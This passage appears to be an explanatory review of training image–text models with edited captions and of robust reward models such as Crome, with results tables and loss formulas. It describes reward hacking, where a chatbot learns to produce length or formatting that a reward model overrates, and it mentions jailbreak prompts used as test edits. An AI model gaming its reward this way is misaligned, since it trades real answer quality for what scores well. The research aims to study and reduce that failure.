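Kamath and colleagues made hard positives for training by asking the language model Llama 2 to reword 591,753 COCO captions without changing their meaning. They trained CLIP on the original captions, each paired with one hard positive and one hard negative (a false caption). One part of the loss lowers the false caption's score, and another keeps the reworded caption's score close to the original's.

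Adding rewordings to the hard negatives raised accuracy on the stricter test by 2.3 points for replaced words and 0.6 points for swapped ones. It also reversed part of the earlier gain, as the share of false replacements that scored higher than the original caption rose from 26.1% to 31.0%. Training on rewordings alone raised that share to 41.5%, above CLIP's 38.4%, much as training on synonyms alone had made language classifiers miss more antonyms.

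Kamath and colleagues also trained on one kind of edit at a time, using true and false versions. A model is inconsistent when exactly one of the two true captions scores higher than the false one.

| Training edits | Replaced words: both true captions win | Replaced words: inconsistent | Swapped words: both true captions win | Swapped words: inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (CLIP) | 46.8% | 23.2% | 49.6% | 21.7% |
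| Swaps only | 51.6% | 18.6% | 61.9% | 21.2% |
| Replacements only | 59.0% | 17.8% | 55.6% | 26.5% |
| Both | 58.0% | 16.9% | 61.1% | 22.9% |

They conclude that learning to tolerate one kind of harmless edit does not help a model tolerate the other. This was true of training on replacements, which made the model less consistent on swaps. Training on swaps improved consistency on replacements, although further training on COCO might explain this by itself. Each model did much better on the kind of edit it had trained on.

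The cost in ordinary accuracy was large. ImageNet accuracy fell from 63.3% to 49.9%, although the main text of the paper describes overall performance as maintained. Most of the loss came from further training on COCO, which lowered accuracy to 53.2% even without edited captions. (Yuksekgonul and colleagues start from 75% for the same version of CLIP, so the two papers probably measured ImageNet accuracy differently.)

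### Image–text models in 2026

Recent versions of CLIP still often miss small edits to captions. *HyFL-CLIP* (2026) tests models on long captions in which a language model has replaced a single word. Two earlier models preferred the true caption to the edited one 52.9% and 54.0% of the time, close to guessing, and the paper's own model did so 62.1% of the time.

Some newer methods try to limit the damage from hard negatives. *Flow-CLIP* (2026) describes two. FSC-CLIP applies the hard-negative loss more selectively to protect what the model learned earlier, and READ-CLIP also trains on paraphrases. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) questions the reliance on hand-made false captions and trains on the individual concepts in a caption instead. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) keeps the hard negatives and adds a second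 training task, which raised NegCLIP's score on one test of relations by 3.1%.

Edited captions can also be wrongly labeled. *FineGen* (2026) points out that changing "a happy dog" to "a playful dog" may leave the caption true, so a program that edits text without seeing the image can produce false negatives. To avoid this, it checks each edited caption against the image before training on it.

Ordinary hard negatives rarely cover negation. According to *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026), CLIP-style models barely distinguish "a dog on the grass" from "a dog not on the grass". Training on artificial negations made some models collapse, so they matched queries with unrelated images.

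Hard negatives are also used to train models that generate text about images. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) reports that one such model, trained to prefer true captions to edited ones, scored 54.8% on Winoground, a difficult test of word order. The paper's method reached 66.0% without retraining by giving a capable model extra information about the structure of the scene. Training on edited captions may therefore matter less for stronger models.

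### Edits that should and should not change a reward

Reward models learn from pairs of answers that people or other models have ranked. If the score of answer A is r(A), the model's probability that A is better than B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). If A scores 2 points higher than B, this probability is 88%. Better answers in the training data are often longer or more neatly formatted, so a model can learn to reward those features instead of quality. A chatbot trained on the reward model's scores then learns to produce those features, which researchers call reward hacking.

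In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a reward model called Crome on two sets of artificial pairs. They start from about 60,000 ranked pairs of answers. For each question, the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as accuracy or completeness.

The first set contains edits that should change the score. Gemini makes the better answer worse or the worse answer better, on one attribute at a time, while changing as little else as possible. In an example from Srivastava and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the original answer about global warming explains that greenhouse gases trap heat, and the degraded one says they make the sky brighter. The reward model learns to score the original higher.

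The second set takes two answers to one question and attaches them to an unrelated question. In one example, two summaries of the themes of a Renaissance comedy become answers to a question about computer cables. Neither answers the new question, so the pair is labeled a tie, regardless of length or style.

The method then discards pairs that an ordinary reward model handles well. It keeps a ranked pair only if that model gives the correct answer a probability below 80%, and a tie only if it gives either answer a probability above 70%. The final training set is about 3.5 times as large as the original.

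With Δ for the difference between two scores, the loss is:

ranked pair: −log σ(Δ)

tied pair: −½ [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ]

A lead of 2 costs 0.13 on a ranked pair if the better answer is ahead, but 1.13 on a tied pair. The lowest possible cost for a tie is 0.69, when both scores are equal. (The paper prints a minus sign in front of the tied term, which would reward large differences between tied answers and is presumably a misprint.)

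The tied pairs are not directly equivalent to hard positives, because a hard positive is still a correct caption, while the tied answers are all off-topic. A reward model could satisfy every tie by checking relevance first and still favour bullet points among relevant answers. The preprint describes the lesson as rewarding bullet points only when the content is relevant.

### How well the paired edits worked

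Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that also borrows answers from other questions but doesn't edit particular attributes. All three start from the language model Gemma 2 9B and take both answers as input together. The table shows how often each picked the better answer.

| Test | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, overall | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
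| RewardBench, safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| RewardBench 2, overall | 58.0% | 62.0% | 63.6% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 33.8% | 37.5% | 31.9% |
| RewardBench pairs whose better answer is at least 100 tokens shorter | 63.5% | 67.7% | 83.2% |
| Held-out pairs from the training source | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |

Performance on data like the training set fell by about a point. For models that score each answer separately, the gain over RRM was also smaller, at 2.0 points on RewardBench. The result for shorter answers is good evidence against a simple preference for longer ones, though it may partly come from safety questions, where a short refusal is often best.

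Harmless edits provide the closest test of sensitivity errors. Srivastava and colleagues used reWordBench, which applies 23 kinds of edit to RewardBench, such as paraphrases, typing errors and added quotation marks. Crome was not trained on any of them, yet it beat RRM on 21, by 9.1 points on average. More than half of the total gain came from four edits that add jailbreak prompts, which are instructions meant to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules, and without those four the average gain was 4.2 points. Crome did 31.1 points worse than RRM on an edit that appends the losing program to the winning one, where it has no effect because the winning program has already returned its result.

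The gains for reward models therefore extend to kinds of harmless edits not used in training more clearly than the gains for captions did. There is less evidence about edits that should lower the score. RewardBench mostly compares separately written answers, so it does not separately measure how often the model misses a small but serious mistake.

The ablation suggests that the score-changing edits accounted for most of the gain on RewardBench. If the bars in the paper's chart follow the order of its legend, those edits alone beat RRM by 3.5 points, and adding the off-topic ties raised the lead to 5.4. Two other kinds of tie added nothing on this benchmark, with a lead of 3.3 points for paraphrased answers and 3.4 for weaker answers rewritten to match the better ones in quality. This conflicts with the statement in the paper's text that every kind of tie beat the score-changing edits alone.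 On harmless edits, the rewritten answers did best, with a lead over RRM of 12.5 points according to the preprint. None of the versions used ties without score-changing edits, so the ablation doesn't show what the ties achieve alone.

The choice of attributes also mattered. When Srivastava and colleagues told Gemini to vary emoji, length, formatting, fluency and use of the passive instead, accuracy on RewardBench fell substantially, so extra data alone does not explain Crome's results. With a weaker editor, Gemma 3 27B, the gain over RRM was 2.6 points instead of 5.3.

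Training with Crome's scores produced a somewhat better chatbot than training with RRM's. In a length-corrected comparison, judges preferred the Crome-trained chatbot's answers to those of a reference model 59.9% of the time, compared with 56.2% for RRM. The preprint also tested choosing the highest-scoring of several answers to harmful requests. Increasing the number of candidates from 2 to 32 raised the share of chosen answers that were harmful from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome, and from 32.8% to 42.1% with the ordinary reward model. Crome therefore slowed this form of reward hacking but did not stop it.

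Later work treats paired data as one of several approaches. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes methods that weaken the influence of misleading features, such as RRM, from those that strengthen the influence of relevant ones, such as Crome. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead divides the model's internal representation into a part that should determine the reward and a part that should not. This resembles the split between semantic and nuisance variables in invertible classifiers and carries a similar risk, because information about quality can end up in the part not used to compute the reward.
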